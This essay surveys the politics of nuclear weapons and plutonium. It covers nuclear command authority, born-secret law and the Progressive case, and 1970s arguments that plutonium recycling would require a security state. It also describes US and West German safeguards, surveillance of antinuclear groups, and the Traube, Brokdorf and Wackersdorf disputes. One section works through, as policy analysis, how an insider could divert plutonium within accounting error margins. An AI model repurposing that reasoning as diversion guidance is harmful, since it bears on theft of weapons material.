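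Many other features of nuclear command vary between states, but not by type of government. India, a democracy, and China, a one-party state, have both kept the weapons out of their soldiers' hands until late in a crisis, while Britain, also a democracy, gives its submarine captains more control over the weapons than India or China gives its generals. Some of the strictest safeguards also divide command. Under a two-person rule, a junior officer can block a senior one. Apartheid South Africa stored the two halves of each bomb in separate vaults, and the president had to send orders to two ministers, who passed codes down parallel chains of command. South Africa had dismantled all six of its bombs by 1991, so a state can also give up the weapons and their command system together.

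Whether one person at the top must make the decision is a separate question. In *NC3 Decision Making*, an essay on nuclear command, control and communications, Wellerstein (2019) says that none of the existing systems is "obvious". He compares the case for a single decider to Plato's argument about the ship's captain, and replies that there are many ways to run a state. The better argument is speed, since a committee may not be able to meet while missiles are in the air. Wellerstein answers that a state could require two people to agree and fall back on one if the other was out of reach. Speed matters much less for a first strike, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations, current reform proposals aim to prevent an unwise first strike.

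Authority over nuclear weapons has been shared before. In 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that neither the United States nor Britain would use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent, and Britain consented in July 1945. The only nuclear attacks in history therefore took place under a rule that required two governments to agree. The rule lapsed soon after the war and never had to work with enemy missiles minutes away, but it is evidence against the claim that only a single authority can control the bomb.

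### Whether the bomb governs the country

Winner warned only that the way the bomb is commanded might spread to the rest of the country. Three later American writers argued that this had happened, or that the bomb was undemocratic from the start.

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist, argued in *Bounding Power* (2007) that nuclear weapons are despotic by nature because one person decides whether to use them, too quickly for deliberation, and the people they would kill have no say. Garry Wills, a historian, argued in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, set a precedent for presidents to run vast undertakings in secret and without Congress, and that the need to guard the bomb then made the wartime emergency permanent. Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar, argued in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that a government with nuclear weapons no longer needs its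 people's consent to wage war. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and Scarry read the right to bear arms as a second check, since it spreads military force across a population that can refuse to fight.

Deudney's point about speed is strongest for arsenals that rely on land-based missiles. American planners want the option of launching these missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, which leaves a president only minutes to decide. A submarine that an enemy cannot find can wait for days, so a state that relies on submarines, as Britain does, has time for more than one person to decide. In this respect, the despotism results from a choice of weapons and strategy.

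Scarry's argument is harder to answer by redesigning the command system. Nixon told a group of congressmen in 1973 that he could pick up a telephone and "in 25 minutes, 70 million people will be dead". A vote in Congress would make such an order more legitimate, but a few hundred people could still carry it out. Earlier governments that wanted to kill on that scale had to persuade or force millions of soldiers to take part, though conscripts often had little chance to refuse.

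### Secrets from birth

Wills's argument is the easiest to check, because secrecy produces laws and court cases. Relyea's *Information, Secrecy, and Atomic Energy* describes how the Manhattan Project limited each worker to the information the job required, investigated some 400,000 employees and monitored private mail. By 1944 its censorship program covered 370 newspapers.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made part of this system permanent. It restricted "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing their explosive material, or using that material to generate power, unless officials decided that publication was safe. Lawyers call such information "born classified" or "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. Other information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The act also required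 loyalty investigations, and when a 1954 revision let private companies into the nuclear industry, their employees who needed access to the data were investigated too.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly in Wisconsin, tested the rule. It had asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer with a few undergraduate science courses, to write about nuclear secrecy. He spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants and asking questions, and worked out an account of how a hydrogen bomb is designed. A draft sent to one reviewer reached the Department of Energy, and the editors then submitted the article to the department to have its accuracy checked. On March 9 a federal court in Milwaukee temporarily banned publication.

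Judge Robert Warren extended the ban later that month. He accepted that it infringed the freedom of the press, but thought wrongly lifting it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981), in *Born Secret*, were less alarmed. They were scientists at a government-funded laboratory who had read the draft and found that it contained errors and gave no exact dimensions. They thought a country starting from the article would still need a multibillion-dollar program to build a bomb, though one of them worried that it might encourage somebody to try.

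The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing similar information. The magazine published the article that November. The ban had lasted about half a year, which DeVolpi and colleagues call the longest prior restraint on publication in American history. Because no appeals court ruled, the born-secret rule remains law, and nobody knows whether it would survive a constitutional challenge. A democracy had censored its press to protect nuclear secrets, but the censorship failed and nobody went to prison.

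Some of the secrecy covered policy as well as weapon designs. In October 1949 the government's scientific advisers urged it not to develop the hydrogen bomb, but the public could not read their report until 1974. DeVolpi and colleagues argue that this secrecy shut citizens out of one of the most important decisions in history while hiding nothing that Soviet physicists could not work out for themselves. A country can debate whether to build a bomb without revealing how to build one. Eisenhower also kept his instructions to his commanders secret, letting only six or seven of them read the text. Burr records that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared a leak would lead allies to restrict the weapons or expel American forces. Yet an enemy who doesn't know that commanders could retaliate after the president's death has less reason to fear retaliation, so keeping this secret may even have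 weakened deterrence.

### What else strengthened the presidency

Secrecy and executive power had other sources too. Relyea notes that official secrecy has a long history in American government. Congress passed the Espionage Act in 1917, and Roosevelt issued an order protecting military secrets in 1940, before the Manhattan Project. Presidents sent marines to occupy Nicaragua in 1912 and Haiti in 1915 without a declaration of war. After 1945 the country acquired a large standing army, a foreign intelligence service and bases around the world. Any of these would have strengthened the presidency without the bomb, and presidents did not need nuclear authority to send troops to Korea or Vietnam.

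Wills could answer that the bomb made the emergency permanent and the president seem indispensable. American history alone cannot settle this, because the bomb and the Cold War arrived together. Other countries offer a little more evidence. In Britain, the power to make war has belonged to the Crown for centuries, but Parliament's influence over it has grown since the country acquired nuclear weapons. In 2013 the House of Commons voted against military action in Syria, and the prime minister gave way, although his successor joined strikes there in 2018 without first asking Parliament. Sweden never built a bomb, but in 1973 it jailed two journalists, Jan Guillou and Peter Bratt, for exposing a secret intelligence agency that spied on Swedish communists.

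## The argument that a plutonium economy needs a security state

Governments guard nuclear weapons with military discipline, which falls mostly on soldiers and people who work with secrets. In the mid-1970s the American nuclear industry wanted to recycle plutonium as reactor fuel, which would have meant that private companies, factory workers and truck drivers handled the explosive material used in those weapons. In *Policing Plutonium* (1975), an article in a Harvard law review, Russell Ayres worked out what might follow if the country tried to protect the industry as strictly as its bombs.

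Ayres conceded that two decades of safeguards, the measures that prevent or detect the theft of nuclear material, had posed no serious threat to civil liberties. Until 1972, separated plutonium went to the military or into long-term storage. After that, plutonium was left mixed with radioactive waste, which deterred thieves. With recycling, thieves could strike while separated plutonium was being shipped to fuel factories, made into fuel, shipped to reactors, or stored there.

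### What the accounts would miss

Nuclear plants had relied mainly on bookkeeping to detect theft. The operator measures the plutonium that enters the plant, the plutonium that leaves and whatever remains inside. The figures never match exactly because no instrument is perfect, so the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated the industry, limited the error for plutonium to 0.5 percent. Ayres argued that a careful employee could take small amounts within that margin until he had enough for a bomb.

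For a plant that handles 5 tonnes of plutonium a year, the margin is 25 kilograms. *The Non-State Adversary*, a chapter of a 1977 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, cites 20 pounds, or about 9 kilograms, as enough for a nuclear explosive, so 25 kilograms would be enough for nearly three. Someone who stole that much over 250 working days would take 100 grams a day, which as metal would fill about a teaspoon. The margin grows with the amount a plant handles, from about half a bomb's worth at 1 tonne a year to more than five bombs' worth at 10 tonnes.

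Accountants check more than once a year, so this somewhat understates their ability to detect theft. If they measure everything every two months, about 833 kilograms pass through between checks, with a margin of about 4.2 kilograms. A thief who takes 4 kilograms each time stays inside the margin at every check. But random errors partly cancel when the accountants combine successive checks. The margin for two checks combined is about 5.9 kilograms, less than the 8 kilograms the thief has taken by then. To stay inside the combined margin for the whole year, about 10.2 kilograms, the thief can take no more than 1.7 kilograms between checks, which is still enough for one bomb a year. Errors that always run in the same direction, such as those of a badly set scale, do not cancel and would hide more theft.

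The problem outlasted the 1970s. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisits a later argument by the physicist Marvin Miller that international inspectors' accounting could not meet its own detection goals at large reprocessing and plutonium fuel plants. Ayres therefore seems right that bookkeeping is not enough. But there are other alternatives to investigating people's lives. A radiation detector at the gate, for example, might catch a worker carrying out a teaspoon a day, whatever the worker's politics.

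### From the worker's file to the city search

Ayres expected the industry to start by vetting its workers. In 1974 Congress had authorized the AEC to reserve sensitive jobs for people whose "character, associations, and loyalty" it had investigated. The AEC had asked for this power because the Supreme Court had ruled that the Coast Guard could not run similar inquiries into merchant seamen without clear authority from Congress. Ayres took the Kerr-McGee nuclear fuel plant in Oklahoma as a warning. The company required workers to take lie detector tests that covered union membership, antinuclear activity, conversations with reporters and affairs with colleagues, and workers who refused were moved to menial jobs.

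He doubted that such questions would reveal a thief, because a determined infiltrator would take care to look innocent and a trustworthy employee might change. Still, he expected the AEC to adopt any measure that reduced the risk even slightly. He thought judges would fear causing a catastrophe by ruling for the employee, and would let the AEC put civilian workers under something like military rules.

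Vetting employees does not protect against outsiders. In 1974 a team led by David Rosenbaum advised the AEC to prepare for an attack by fifteen highly trained men, up to three of them insiders. The team wanted the FBI, the CIA and other agencies to gather intelligence on groups that might attack, chiefly by infiltrating them. Possible thieves included criminals, radicals and foreign agents, most of whom would hide their identities. Ayres therefore concluded that everyone would be a potential suspect, which extended his argument from the plant to the whole society.

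Ayres found little in American law to stop such surveillance. The Supreme Court allowed almost unlimited use of informers. Wiretaps needed a judge's warrant, but judges had refused none of the 816 applications made in 1971 and only five of 860 in 1972. A federal court had also accepted a warrantless tap on the Jewish Defense League in New York because the group's activities might provoke Soviet retaliation against Americans in Moscow. Ayres thought the same reasoning would permit warrantless taps in most plutonium plots. However, an appeals court reversed that decision in June 1975, so judges were less compliant on this point than he had feared.

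If thieves got away with plutonium, Ayres thought the case for "literally turning the country upside down" would be overwhelming. Enclosed plutonium gives off so little penetrating radiation that he thought it would be about as hard to find as gold or heroin, and police would have to search buildings by hand. The Fourth Amendment normally requires a warrant that names a particular place. But in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court had allowed warrants for housing inspections across a whole area, weighing the public need against the intrusion. Ayres expected judges to apply the same test to a stolen bomb and always find that the need outweighed the intrusion.

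Ayres expected martial law to follow the search powers. The Supreme Court had held since the Civil War that the army may not try civilians where the ordinary courts are open. He doubted that this rule would survive a nuclear threat to a city, or that any judge would order a president to withdraw troops during one. He foresaw curfews, detention and perhaps military trials, and suggested that Congress at least guarantee a full review by civilian courts afterwards. If the thieves set a deadline of only a few hours, he expected searches without any evidence and brutal interrogations, which "would approach the establishment of tyranny".

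Ayres showed mainly that the law would probably not prevent these measures. His argument that officials would take them rested largely on the size of the danger. His main concern was timing, because a court or Congress could weigh civil liberties calmly against cheaper fuel before recycling began, but once there was plutonium on the roads, the threat would be real and would outweigh those liberties. He therefore argued that federal environmental law required the AEC to publish the effects on civil liberties before it decided, and that with those effects included it was "virtually impossible" to make a compelling case for recycling.

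The AEC's draft statement on recycling, issued in August 1974, did not discuss civil liberties. After criticism from the President's Council on Environmental Quality and others, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, decided to rewrite the safeguards section.

### How real the threat of theft was

The debate owed much to *Nuclear theft* (1974), a report for the Ford Foundation by Mason Willrich, a law professor, and Theodore Taylor, who had designed nuclear weapons. They argued that a few people, perhaps even one working alone, could build a crude bomb within weeks from about 10 kilograms of plutonium oxide and some high explosive. They thought good physical protection could keep this risk very low.

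A British inquiry tested the claim about bombs. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution's *Nuclear Power and the Environment* (1976) is generally known as the Flowers report after its chairman, the nuclear physicist Brian Flowers. The commissioners saw no reason to doubt that a determined group could make a device with the force of a few tonnes of TNT, small enough to carry in a vehicle and lethal through its radiation for several hundred meters. British officials were more skeptical than American ones about a yield of 100 tonnes or more. Flowers and his colleagues consulted physicists in both countries, who judged it possible but unpredictable. (In 1994 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences gave a much higher figure, one to ten kilotons.)

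It was harder to establish whether anyone would try. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that American officials had recorded 288 threats or violent incidents connected with nuclear sites and offices between 1969 and 1975. These included 240 bomb threats, 22 cases of arson or suspicious fires, 14 bombings or attempted bombings, and 12 break-ins or other breaches of security. The Office also reported 38 hoaxes by people who claimed to have a nuclear weapon or radioactive material. It found no evidence that any criminal or terrorist group had ever tried to obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a weapon.

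They added that this might continue because terrorists wanted attention and concessions, and mass murder might turn their own supporters against them. No single terrorist attack in the previous fifty years had killed more than 150 people, though terrorists could have killed far more with ordinary explosives. One specialist thought gangsters might hold a city hostage, but another replied that organized crime depended on the public's tolerance, which nuclear blackmail would end.

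But *The Non-State Adversary* also gives reasons not to rely on the record. Few reactors had operated, almost no plutonium had been in commerce, and most new terrorist groups had gone unnoticed until their first attack. Existing protection was weak too. In 1976 regulators reviewed whether fifteen facilities that held weapons material could each withstand one dishonest employee or three well-armed attackers, a far smaller threat than Rosenbaum's fifteen men. They judged only eight adequate against both. The record makes it doubtful that anyone was about to steal plutonium in 1977, but it is poor evidence about a plutonium industry, which did not yet exist.

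### A cost, a danger or a certainty

Writers who agreed that plutonium endangered liberty disagreed about how firmly one could predict the outcome. John Barton, a Stanford law professor, wrote a study for the NRC in October 1975. *Nuclear Power and the Security Imperative* (Diamond, 1981) recounts the study's most dramatic passages, in which armed forces occupy whole regions after a theft, tanks patrol the streets, troops search houses without warrants, and the authorities detain dissidents.

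In *The Civil Liberties Implications of a Nuclear Emergency*, Barton (1981) recalled concluding in his earlier study that the most serious threat was the general surveillance that might accompany plutonium recycling, and that crises mattered less. That ranking makes sense because the surveillance would outlast any crisis and continue as long as the industry did. Barton considered the risk serious but thought policy could limit it, and in 1975 he was undecided about whether Congress should pass special emergency laws in advance.

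The Flowers commission said it was concerned with the next fifty years rather than the present or even the next decade. It wrote that an effective security service would have to do more than react to thefts. The service would need to infiltrate dangerous organizations, monitor nuclear workers and members of the public, and have powers to search and to clear whole areas. The commission reported the fear that this would bring "gradual but inexorable infringements of personal freedom", and found it remarkable that it had seen no unease on the subject in any official document.

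Flowers and his colleagues still treated the loss of liberty as a harm to be weighed, though nobody could quantify it. They recommended against relying on plutonium unless there was no reasonable alternative, and wanted Parliament and the public to decide openly. Both sides could therefore quote them. According to Hansard (1977), the official record of Parliament, environment secretary Peter Shore pointed out that they had also said abandoning nuclear fission would be neither wise nor justified. *What did British nuclear report really say*, an article giving the American electric industry's view, said the commission had generally given nuclear power a clean bill of health.

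Robert Jungk, an Austrian writer and campaigner, was certain that nuclear power would require a security state. He wrote *The Nuclear State* (Jungk, 1977) after police and demonstrators had fought at reactor sites in West Germany, including Brokdorf, near Hamburg. He argued that peaceful and military uses of the atom were not fundamentally different, so nuclear power now endangered citizens in their own countries. The same clashes had made the American analysts worry that opponents of nuclear power were merging with violent extremists. Jungk saw the helmets and barbed wire as an early view of the state that reactors would require. The clashes are compatible with both readings, and the harsh police response may have reflected the needs of the technology or only how that government treated protest.

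Ayres wrote that no system of safeguards, however restrictive, would stop every theft. Jungk went further. In a passage that Diamond quotes, he wrote that no degree of repression, not even running a whole country like a prison camp, could rule out nuclear blackmail. If they were right, even a security state would not make plutonium completely safe, which weakens the argument for having one.

### Weinberg's bargain

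Ayres ended his article by quoting Alvin Weinberg, a supporter of nuclear power who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory and had helped develop reactors there since the Second World War. Weinberg wrote in *Science* in 1972 that "We nuclear people have made a Faustian bargain with society". He argued that breeder reactors would supply unlimited energy, but that in return society would have to provide "both a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that it was not used to.

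Weinberg thought the bargain was worth making. He observed that nuclear weapons had already produced a "military priesthood" to guard them, and expected peaceful reactors to need a similar permanent body of experts to watch over the plants and the waste for generations. He also proposed putting reactors and fuel factories together in "nuclear parks" so that plutonium would not have to travel on public roads.

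His agreement with the critics is important because he had no reason to exaggerate the burden. He accepted the argument's first premise, that somebody must do a demanding job for as long as the technology exists, and agreed that this makes demands on society as well as on engineers. But he did not accept that the job requires secret police. His worries were mainly about accidents and waste, and guarding against those takes knowledge and patience more than informers. Surveillance also doesn't make an institution last. If plutonium does require centuries of political stability, that rules out dictatorships as readily as democracies. The Flowers commission did not expect any country, whatever its politics, to stay stable for that long.

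### The objections made at the time

Set out like Hayes's argument, the case for thinking that a plutonium economy needs a security state has four premises:

1. Plutonium fuel is safe enough only if somebody prevents nearly every theft and quickly recovers anything that thieves take.
2. Only a security state can do this, because accounting and guards will miss some insiders and armed groups.
3. Its powers will reach the whole society, because anyone might be a thief and the courts will not restrain them.
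4. A country that builds the industry will keep it and will impose these powers, at the latest after the first serious theft.

Critics of the first premise questioned the standard of safety. The Office of Technology Assessment described one position in the public debate, that Americans should knowingly accept a small permanent risk of theft to protect their freedoms. Its supporters argued that trying to reduce the risk almost to zero would lead to the most intrusive methods. Supporters of recycling added that the country already lived with nerve gas, dangerous bacteria and vulnerable dams. The reply was that a nuclear explosion could kill tens of thousands of people. That is a strong reason for a high standard of safety, but perfect safety is impossible if Jungk and Ayres were right. The argument then needs a level of risk that a security state can achieve and a freer country cannot, and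 none of its advocates specified one.

Critics challenged the second premise by proposing other ways to protect plutonium. An operator could "spike" it with highly radioactive material to make it dangerous to steal. It could also build the fuel factory beside the reprocessing plant, in a "nuclear park", or mix the plutonium with uranium before shipping it, so that no pure plutonium traveled. Ayres himself listed spiking and nuclear parks as methods that cost more but threaten liberty less, which makes part of his requirement a question of cost. The analysts thought that if such plants could also withstand an attack by a large armed group, the government might not need to watch the public at all.

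Insiders would remain a problem, though a smaller one than early critics assumed. Their projections for 2020 included some 2,000 reactors and more than a million plutonium workers. By 1977 the official forecast for 2000 was that at most 20,000 people would need clearance, fewer than the defense industry already cleared, and that 13,000 of them would need a full investigation. Three lawyers advising the NRC, Timothy Dyk, Daniel Marcus and William Kolasky, proposed that it compare the options for each safeguard and choose the one that restricted liberty least. The analysts doubted that this restraint would last, because security officers tend to press for tighter measures. They also pointed out that a worker in a small town with one large plutonium plant has little real freedom to refuse its rules.

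Barton questioned whether the third premise was specific to plutonium. Judges had already relaxed the usual rules for airport searches and for protecting the president, and he thought a nuclear threat would add another exception. The Supreme Court had remarked in *Camara* that searching an entire city for stolen goods could hardly be justified. Barton still expected judges to approve a search for plutonium, but thought that sensors on a truck or helicopter might narrow it to a single house. He was sure that no American court would uphold brutal interrogation.

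Barton also took some comfort from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, after which the public blamed the government rather than offering it more power. But no enemy had caused that accident, and he thought that a theft by foreign terrorists might produce the opposite reaction.

John Shattuck, in *Response* (1981), answered Barton from the viewpoint of the American Civil Liberties Union. He agreed that official secrecy, the peacetime draft and foreign intelligence had weakened rights in a similar way, but thought nuclear security differed because it reached into private industry and, above all, because it protected weapons material. He worried more about the clearances and surveillance meant to prevent emergencies than about the emergencies themselves, and more about a slow change in what the public would accept than about any single measure. Despite their differences, both men expected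 prevention to do more lasting harm than crises. If other threats bring the same powers, that harm is still real, though plutonium is only one of its causes.

The fourth premise drew objections from both sides of the nuclear debate. Supporters of recycling pointed out that the industry would grow slowly, so the government could correct its safeguards along the way. According to Hansard (1976), Tony Benn, the British energy secretary, answered the Flowers report by saying that the government already took strict measures to protect plutonium. His department thought that if the safety and environmental problems could not be solved, Britain could turn to other energy sources or use less energy. The commissioners feared that by then it would be too late, since a country could gradually become dependent while the alternatives went undeveloped. In *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future*, Weinberg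 wrote that a main source of energy that a third of the public feared or rejected was "not going to survive".

Opponents replied that even if the first safeguards respected civil liberties, one successful theft would lead an outraged public to abandon those protections. Hayes had made the same prediction, but there was no case to test it against. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that neither logic nor evidence could settle the choice, because every position rested on a judgment about how officials, companies and voters would behave. That conclusion was fair in 1977, because the countries that would separate plutonium on a large scale had barely begun.

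## How the United States and West Germany guarded nuclear power

On April 7, 1977, President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would indefinitely defer commercial reprocessing and the recycling of plutonium. He worried mainly that other countries would turn civilian plutonium into bombs, as India had done in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor. The NRC then dropped its study of recycling, along with the security section it had promised to rewrite. Ronald Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but no company built a plant, largely because uranium had turned out to be plentiful and cheap. The government's remaining breeder project, at Clinch River in Tennessee, lasted until 1983, when Congress stopped paying for it. Its estimated cost had risen from about $400 million to more than $3 billion.

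By 1981 Barton considered it very unlikely that the country would recycle plutonium in any quantity. High interest rates, regulatory delays and slower growth in demand had held back the whole industry. He now worried more about terrorists who might obtain weapons material from a military program or a foreign source. In 1975 he had been undecided about passing emergency laws in advance, but he now thought them unnecessary and harmful because they might weaken ordinary rights too.

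### What American reactors got instead

Without reprocessing, the plutonium stays in spent fuel that is too radioactive to steal easily, so guards at American reactors mainly have to prevent sabotage. Civil libertarians had feared a federal plutonium police, but the NRC left security to private guards and let them shoot only in self-defense or in defense of others, as any citizen may. It also told them to stand between an intruder and whatever they were protecting, so that an intruder who kept coming would threaten the guard, who could then shoot in self-defense.

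The rules for vetting workers depended on the material they handled. Gerald Charnoff, a lawyer for nuclear utilities, recalled that the NRC had proposed government-style loyalty clearances for reactor workers. The industry objected, and in 1980 the NRC settled for background and psychological checks that did not cover a worker's beliefs or sex life. People who handled weapons material in fuel plants still needed a clearance. Shattuck's list of grounds for refusing one included homosexuality and close relatives in a hostile country.

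This contrast gives some support to the argument about plutonium, since the more intrusive rules applied where there was material that could be used to make a bomb. But the ban on homosexuals came from the general clearance rules of the time, and the government later dropped the ban while keeping its plutonium.

The checks on reactor workers became stricter over the following decade. From 1990 the NRC required random drug and alcohol tests, and it soon added standard background investigations and ongoing observation of employees' behavior. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it ordered plants to prepare for stronger attackers, and the number of guards rose from about 5,000 to about 8,000 within a few years. According to Diamond, a security trainer at Georgia Power had complained in 1981 that his guards could carry only revolvers and shotguns, but a 2005 law let the NRC authorize machine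 guns.

The same law requires a mock attack on each plant at least every three years. The NRC describes the method in its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025. Special operations soldiers help inspectors write the scenarios, and a mock force then tries to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool. A second shift of guards protects the plant during the exercise.

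| Security of US reactors and two fuel plants in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Security inspections | 162 |
| Problems found | 64 |
| Problems that led to stronger enforcement | 2 |
| Mock attacks | 33 |
| Guards defended the site effectively | 30 |
| Attackers "destroyed" some of the equipment they needed to | 1 |
| Guards failed | 2 |

The guards failed in about 6 percent of the exercises. They might do better or worse in a real attack, since plants know roughly when an exercise will take place and face only a force of the size the NRC requires them to plan for, which is secret. The program fails Alfvén's standard, which allows no successful sabotage anywhere. American regulators have accepted a lower standard, with between zero and two failed exercises a year since 2018. They are also relaxing some requirements. The NRC plans to merge eleven security inspection procedures into four, and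 after 2028 it intends to observe a single exercise that each plant runs itself. Critics in the 1970s expected security measures only to accumulate. For several decades they mostly did, but the process can be reversed.

Most of this affects only people who work at or visit the 94 reactors that the NRC counted in 2025. The two fuel plants in its report, in Virginia and Tennessee, are closer to the case that worried Ayres, because private companies there handle highly enriched uranium, which is easier to make into a bomb than plutonium. The companies protect it against theft as well as sabotage with armed guards, clearances and accounting, without anyone searching the neighboring towns. But two sites are much easier to protect than an industry that ships bomb material to hundreds of reactors.

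### Lie detectors and files on opponents

The Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma, whose lie-detector tests had alarmed Ayres, made plutonium fuel for a government test reactor. Karen Silkwood, a laboratory worker and union representative, complained to regulators about safety in September 1974. Investigators later found at least partial substance in 20 of the union's 39 complaints. On November 7 the company's radiation safety staff found plutonium on Silkwood and in her apartment. Six days later she died in a car crash on her way to meet a union official and a *New York Times* reporter. The contamination came to no more than 0.0003 grams, roughly a thirty-millionth of what a bomb needs. But it probably had not come from an accident at work, so somebody had apparently carried plutonium out of the plant.

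The company therefore had a real security problem when it brought in the lie detectors. But the union charged that Kerr-McGee was using the tests to find out who had talked to the union and to government inspectors, according to a report by Congress's General Accounting Office, GAO (1975). The company moved several workers to an isolated warehouse, fired a former union committeeman and gave the local chairman the dirtiest job in the plant. The GAO did not judge the charge. If it was true, Kerr-McGee used plutonium security to punish its critics, much as McCormick had used molding machines against his union. Time reported that the plant closed in 1976. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using lie detectors, but exempted firms hiring guards for nuclear and other power facilities.

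Outside the plants, police and utilities watched people who opposed nuclear power. Jay Peterzell, of the Center for National Security Studies in Washington, counted the cases since 1973 that he could document.

| Activity against antinuclear groups | Cases |
|---|---|
| Photographing members or noting their license plates | 31 |
| Trying to disrupt or discredit a group | 18 |
| Keeping files of information that was not public | 14 |
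| Infiltrating a group or its closed meetings | 14 |
| Secretly monitoring open meetings | 11 |
| Wiretapping, proven or alleged | 4 |
| Burglary | at least 1 |

In 1979, police conducted a highly visible investigation of a Pennsylvania group and found no crime, but three-quarters of the group's members left afterward. In California, an undercover officer urged protesters to use violence, then stayed with the group after its arrest and gave its lawyers false information. Georgia Power had nine investigators and an annual budget of $750,000 for such work.

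Peterzell left open whether this was the surveillance that nuclear power requires. He found no coordinated national campaign, and more than 40 percent of the incidents involved private organizations. Frank Donner, a civil liberties lawyer who spoke after him, cited a former investigator who said that Georgia Power had targeted anyone likely to oppose higher electricity rates. This reminded Donner of the 1920s, when employers hired detectives to spy on unions. A search for thieves or saboteurs would not explain targeting opponents of rate increases. David Kairys and Julie Shapiro, in *Remedies for Private Intelligence Abuses* (1981), also found no sign that the government had required or suggested the spying.

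They did find that victims had little recourse. In 1974 the Supreme Court had ruled that the operator of Three Mile Island, a state-regulated monopoly, was not acting as the state when it cut off a customer's power. The Constitution therefore did not bind private utilities, and no law stopped them from infiltrating a group. Writers who feared a security state had focused on officials evading the courts, but in this case companies could do so more easily.

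Some utilities cited nuclear security when they sought police powers. In 1975 Virginia's electric company asked the state legislature for its own police force, with powers of arrest throughout the state and access to confidential records. According to Fifth Estate's *Nukes and Civil Liberties* (1977), the company's security chief said it needed these powers to meet federal nuclear standards. The legislature granted powers of arrest only on the company's property, and the company went on to operate its reactors.

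Peterzell and Donner were speaking at a symposium at New York University in September 1981, whose editors called the industry's need for security "inherently hostile to the American tradition of civil liberties". Diamond, who presented the main critical paper, thought nuclear power was "terrific technology" that its managers had run badly, and he asked how much of customers' money utilities should be allowed to spend on watching them. Charnoff replied that he had worked for about twenty utilities and saw incidents but no pattern, and that people already accepted metal detectors and armed guards at airports. Another panelist, Renee Parsons, said in the *Discussion* (1981) that the two sides had no common base of facts.

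Peter Bradford, an NRC commissioner, drew a useful distinction between existing reactors and plutonium fuel. He said that closing every existing reactor would not noticeably increase his own liberties, but that plutonium fuel would make the problem worse "by several orders of magnitude". He also said that nuclear power was not the only energy source with such problems, and recalled the violence against union organizers in the coal fields. When he served on Maine's utility commission, bombers in a dispute unrelated to nuclear power wrecked an electric company's computer center and threatened the commission's hearing on electricity rates. The commissioners moved the hearing to an armory and made people give their names.

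### Traube, Kalkar and Brokdorf

West Germany came closer to what Hayes and Jungk had predicted. Klaus Traube managed the company that was building a breeder reactor at Kalkar. The domestic intelligence service learned that he knew a lawyer who had contacts with terrorists, one of whom took part in the 1975 raid on oil ministers in Vienna. Around New Year 1976 its agents broke into Traube's house and hid a microphone. They found nothing, but he lost his job. When *Der Spiegel* exposed the operation in February 1977, Interior Minister Werner Maihofer defended it as an emergency measure, arguing that a terrorist with help from inside the nuclear industry could threaten the whole country.

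This was the reasoning that Ayres had expected from American officials, and it came from a liberal minister in a democracy. After the bugging was exposed, Maihofer soon had to admit that the suspicion was unfounded, and Traube became one of the best-known critics of nuclear power. Maihofer resigned in 1978, mainly over police failures in the search for a kidnapped industrialist, but the bugging had already weakened him. At the time of the bugging, West Germany was fighting the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, and was checking the loyalty of applicants for all kinds of public jobs. Traube's position made him look dangerous, but terrorism was much of the reason the state was looking for threats.

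The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the Kalkar breeder reactor case in 1978. A lower court had doubted that the Atomic Energy Act of 1959 could authorize a technology with such far-reaching consequences, since parliament had hardly considered them when it passed the act. The Constitutional Court upheld the act. It held that citizens had to accept the small risk that remains after every practical precaution, and that parliament and the government should decide uncertain cases. The judges added that parliament might have to reconsider if new developments undermined its decision. In 1979 the Bundestag set up a commission on nuclear policy, which included the effect on society among its criteria for comparing energy systems. Builders finished the reactor in the mid-1980s, but the state government refused the final license, and the federal government gave up the project in 1991, after about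 7 billion marks had been spent.

The dispute at Brokdorf, near Hamburg, was over the right to protest. In February 1981 the local authority banned demonstrations across about 210 square kilometers around the reactor site. Tens of thousands of people came anyway and met thousands of police. The Constitutional Court ruled in 1985 that the ban had gone too far. It held that officials may forbid a demonstration only when there are clear signs of immediate danger, that they should cooperate with its organizers, and that violence by a few does not cancel the rights of the peaceful majority. The ruling is still the basis of German law on assembly. The conflict over the reactor led to more legal protection for protesters, but only four years after the ban. The reactor opened in 1986 and ran until 2021.

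### Wackersdorf and the German exit

West German utilities also wanted a large reprocessing plant. They first chose Gorleben in Lower Saxony, but in 1979 the state's premier, Ernst Albrecht, concluded that the plant was not politically feasible. Bavaria then offered a site at Wackersdorf. Hans Schuierer, the head of the district, refused to approve the plans, so the Bavarian parliament passed a law that let the state act in his place. In 1986 police dropped tear gas on demonstrators from helicopters. Three years later the utilities abandoned the half-built plant because reprocessing in France would cost less.

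Germany's federal government agreed with the utilities in 2000 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010 but reversed itself after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011. The last three reactors closed on April 15, 2023.

The historian Frank Uekötter regards this history as a success for democracy. In *Atomare Demokratie* (2022), according to a review by Dolores Augustine (2024), he argues that West German elites committed themselves to nuclear power with too little public debate, and that a robust democratic culture later led the country to wisely give it up. He sees the achievement in the debates of 1977 to 1979, when books, parliamentary hearings and court cases forced activists to learn the subject and find arguments that would convince a judge. He thinks the protest movement itself was weak, and that the police mostly used force judiciously.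 He makes an exception of Wackersdorf, where he thinks the bitterness was bad for democracy.

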